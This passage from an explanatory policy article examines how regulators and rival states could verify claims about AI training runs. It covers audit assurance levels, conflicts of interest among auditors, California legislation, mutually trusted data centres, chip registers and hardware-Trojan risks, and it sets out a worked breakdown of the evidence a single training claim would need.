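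Such proofs are currently too expensive for large training runs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calls cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and would rather add a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to each AI chip. IFP estimates that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could develop this far enough for industry to take over. It compares the device to the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove how far the cars had been driven. But dishonest sellers learned to wind odometers back, and the guarantee processor could be vulnerable to similar tampering. Somebody would also have to check its design and fabrication.

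For a regulator checking a company in its own country, a vetted auditor is probably the best choice for now. The methods are available, and the state can punish an auditor who leaks or lies. That doesn't help a foreign government, which has no authority over the auditor.

### Who checks and who pays

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing a system and mostly accept what the company says about its training. Brundage and colleagues estimate this costs $300,000 to $600,000. A level 2 audit costs $1 million or more and includes samples of the training logs and data, but the auditors still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

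At level 3, auditors get all the training data and cryptographic evidence of the training run. They could catch most concealment, but not a compromised chip supply chain. They check the hardware only at level 4, through destructive tests on samples and short-notice inspections. A claim that covers both data and chips would therefore need level 4. The paper describes both levels as infeasible at present, but says level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments begin soon.

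The estimated cost of levels 3 and 4, several million dollars a year, looks low for checking a claim about chips. Judging by NDIA's figures, comparing just one large accelerator with its layout could cost about that much.

Developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason to be lenient. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that some assessors may own shares in the companies they assess, or later take jobs there.

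Licensing the auditors may not be enough. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that the US government had certified the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad loans before the 2008 crash. Banks paid for the ratings and could go to another agency if one refused to give a top rating.

Two proposals would weaken this incentive. Companies and governments could pay into a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Or a public authority could assign auditors to companies. Evidence from pollution auditing favours doing both. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund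 and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. They were about 80% less likely than the usual auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Rechecks might work less well for AI, because repeating an AI audit is much harder than measuring a chimney's smoke again.

In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 November the governor released an expert panel's recommendations, which would make independent testing compulsory throughout training and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors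 to companies. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

At the federal level, six companies promised in September to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that evaluators have no uniform rules. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would put outside evaluators in the leading companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists questions still open in late November, including who would license and pay the auditors and whether a company would have to fix a model that fails.

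Insurers could act sooner than legislators. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Miles Brundage expects some insurers to demand audits before covering companies that build AI or rely heavily on it. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has more reason than the developer to want a strict auditor. But it may care little about harms it doesn't cover.

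### Checking between rival states

Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Agreeing on an evaluator is harder for countries that suspect each other of sabotage. A neutral authority like the one Ilhan and colleagues propose would need inspectors from several countries, a budget that no single member could cut off, and access to factories in all of them.

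*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states couldn't yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. One of its schemes includes a data centre that both sides have inspected, where programs check secret data and release only the result.

A neutral data centre still needs chips, and one side or the other will suspect whoever made them. Cankaya points out that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both parties to a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya proposes a system that doesn't need any mutually trusted chips. It combines the hashing devices on network cables that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues describe with a way to check the original data behind hashes that the verifier picks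 at random:

1. The developer's side loads the data into an isolated room in the same building.
2. Two computers, one trusted by each side, check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation.
3. A result leaves the room only if both computers agree.

The few components that both sides must inspect contain no digital logic. One is a splitter that copies a light signal. It is made of fused optical fibres, so an inspector can check it under a microscope. Each government needs a computer that it trusts, which is much easier to find than one that both trust. However, the proposal is a draft, and it relies on guards and inspections to stop anyone from bypassing the devices on the cables.

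It also covers only the data centres that the verifier knows about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, and would add whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Chip records could help with that search. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that an international body would probably have to monitor the relevant factories and keep a register of all powerful AI chips. If a factory made 100,000 accelerators and the known data centres and warehouses contain only 90,000, inspectors know to look for the other 10,000.

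Governments have to start this work before they sign a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists mutually trusted data centres and tracking existing chips among the measures that need substantial preparation. It estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years.

### One claim, part by part

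Suppose a developer claims that "model M was trained only on dataset D, on chips from lot L". A single lot is unrealistic for a large run, because it yields perhaps 1,500 large accelerator processors. A run on 20,000 accelerators would need at least 14 lots, and the memory would come from other lots. The developer would have to list all of them, including the lots of any replacement parts installed during the run.

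Each part of the claim needs its own evidence:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | First missing standard |
|---|---|---|
| "Model M" | Signed hashes of the weight files | None for exact copies, but no rule for compressed versions |
| "was trained" | A log of the checkpoints, code and settings, and segments that a verifier has retrained | A common format for the log and an agreed error limit |
| "only" | An account of every change since the random starting weights, including fine-tuning | A definition of a complete account that also covers reinforcement learning |
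| "on dataset D" | One published hash that covers every file, and records of sources and processing | A rule that the record must include hashes of the files used |
| "on chips" | Attestations from all the accelerators | A format that ties thousands of attestations to one training run |
| "from lot L" | The maker's record of each chip's wafer, masks and memory | An agreed minimum record for each chip |
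| Implied: nobody altered the chips | A comparison of sample chips with the layout | A test with known error rates for current chips |

The first serious gap is the training log. Researchers have published several protocols, but no standards body seems to have adopted one or set an error limit. This is a good place to start because a committee could base a draft on existing experiments and revise it as researchers test larger models.

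The test for altered chips will take longer because the research it depends on isn't finished. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design code as an open problem, so a committee that set a pass mark today would be guessing.

The developer could close some of the gaps on the data side by training in a secure enclave. The chips would then sign a statement that a published program read the files in D and produced the weights of M. To trust that statement, the verifier has to assume that the chips ran the program as written, hashed everything they read, and kept their signing keys secret. A Trojan could make any of these assumptions false. For example, a hidden circuit could let a second program add documents to memory after the hashing step. The signature and the hash of D would both be correct, but the claim that M was trained only on D would be false.

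The data claim therefore inherits any doubt about the factory. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 90% chance that the chips are honest, and would be 99% sure of the data claim if they were. If the chips are corrupt, the attestation is worthless, and the verifier goes back to an earlier estimate of, say, 50%. Overall confidence in the data claim is then

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 94%.

Perfect enclave software would raise the verifier's confidence in the claim only to 95%. Raising confidence in the chips from 90% to 99% would raise confidence in the claim to 98.5%, so the verifier should spend the next dollar on the chips. Collecting more attestations from the same lots wouldn't help, since every chip in them could contain the same Trojan.

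A verifier can reduce this dependence by retraining random segments on chips from another foundry. An attacker would then have to corrupt both kinds of chip in compatible ways. TSMC makes most of the leading accelerators, so the other foundry's chips might be older or slower. The error limit would also have to allow for the difference in hardware. Random retraining can still miss a small amount of extra data.

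Until the missing standards exist, the developer could make a narrower claim: "The files with these hashes are model M. An auditor we did not choose or pay retrained 5% of the run on another company's chips, using files that match the published hash of D, and found no difference above the limit we had agreed on." This leaves out the lots and the word "only", but an auditor could disprove it if it were false.
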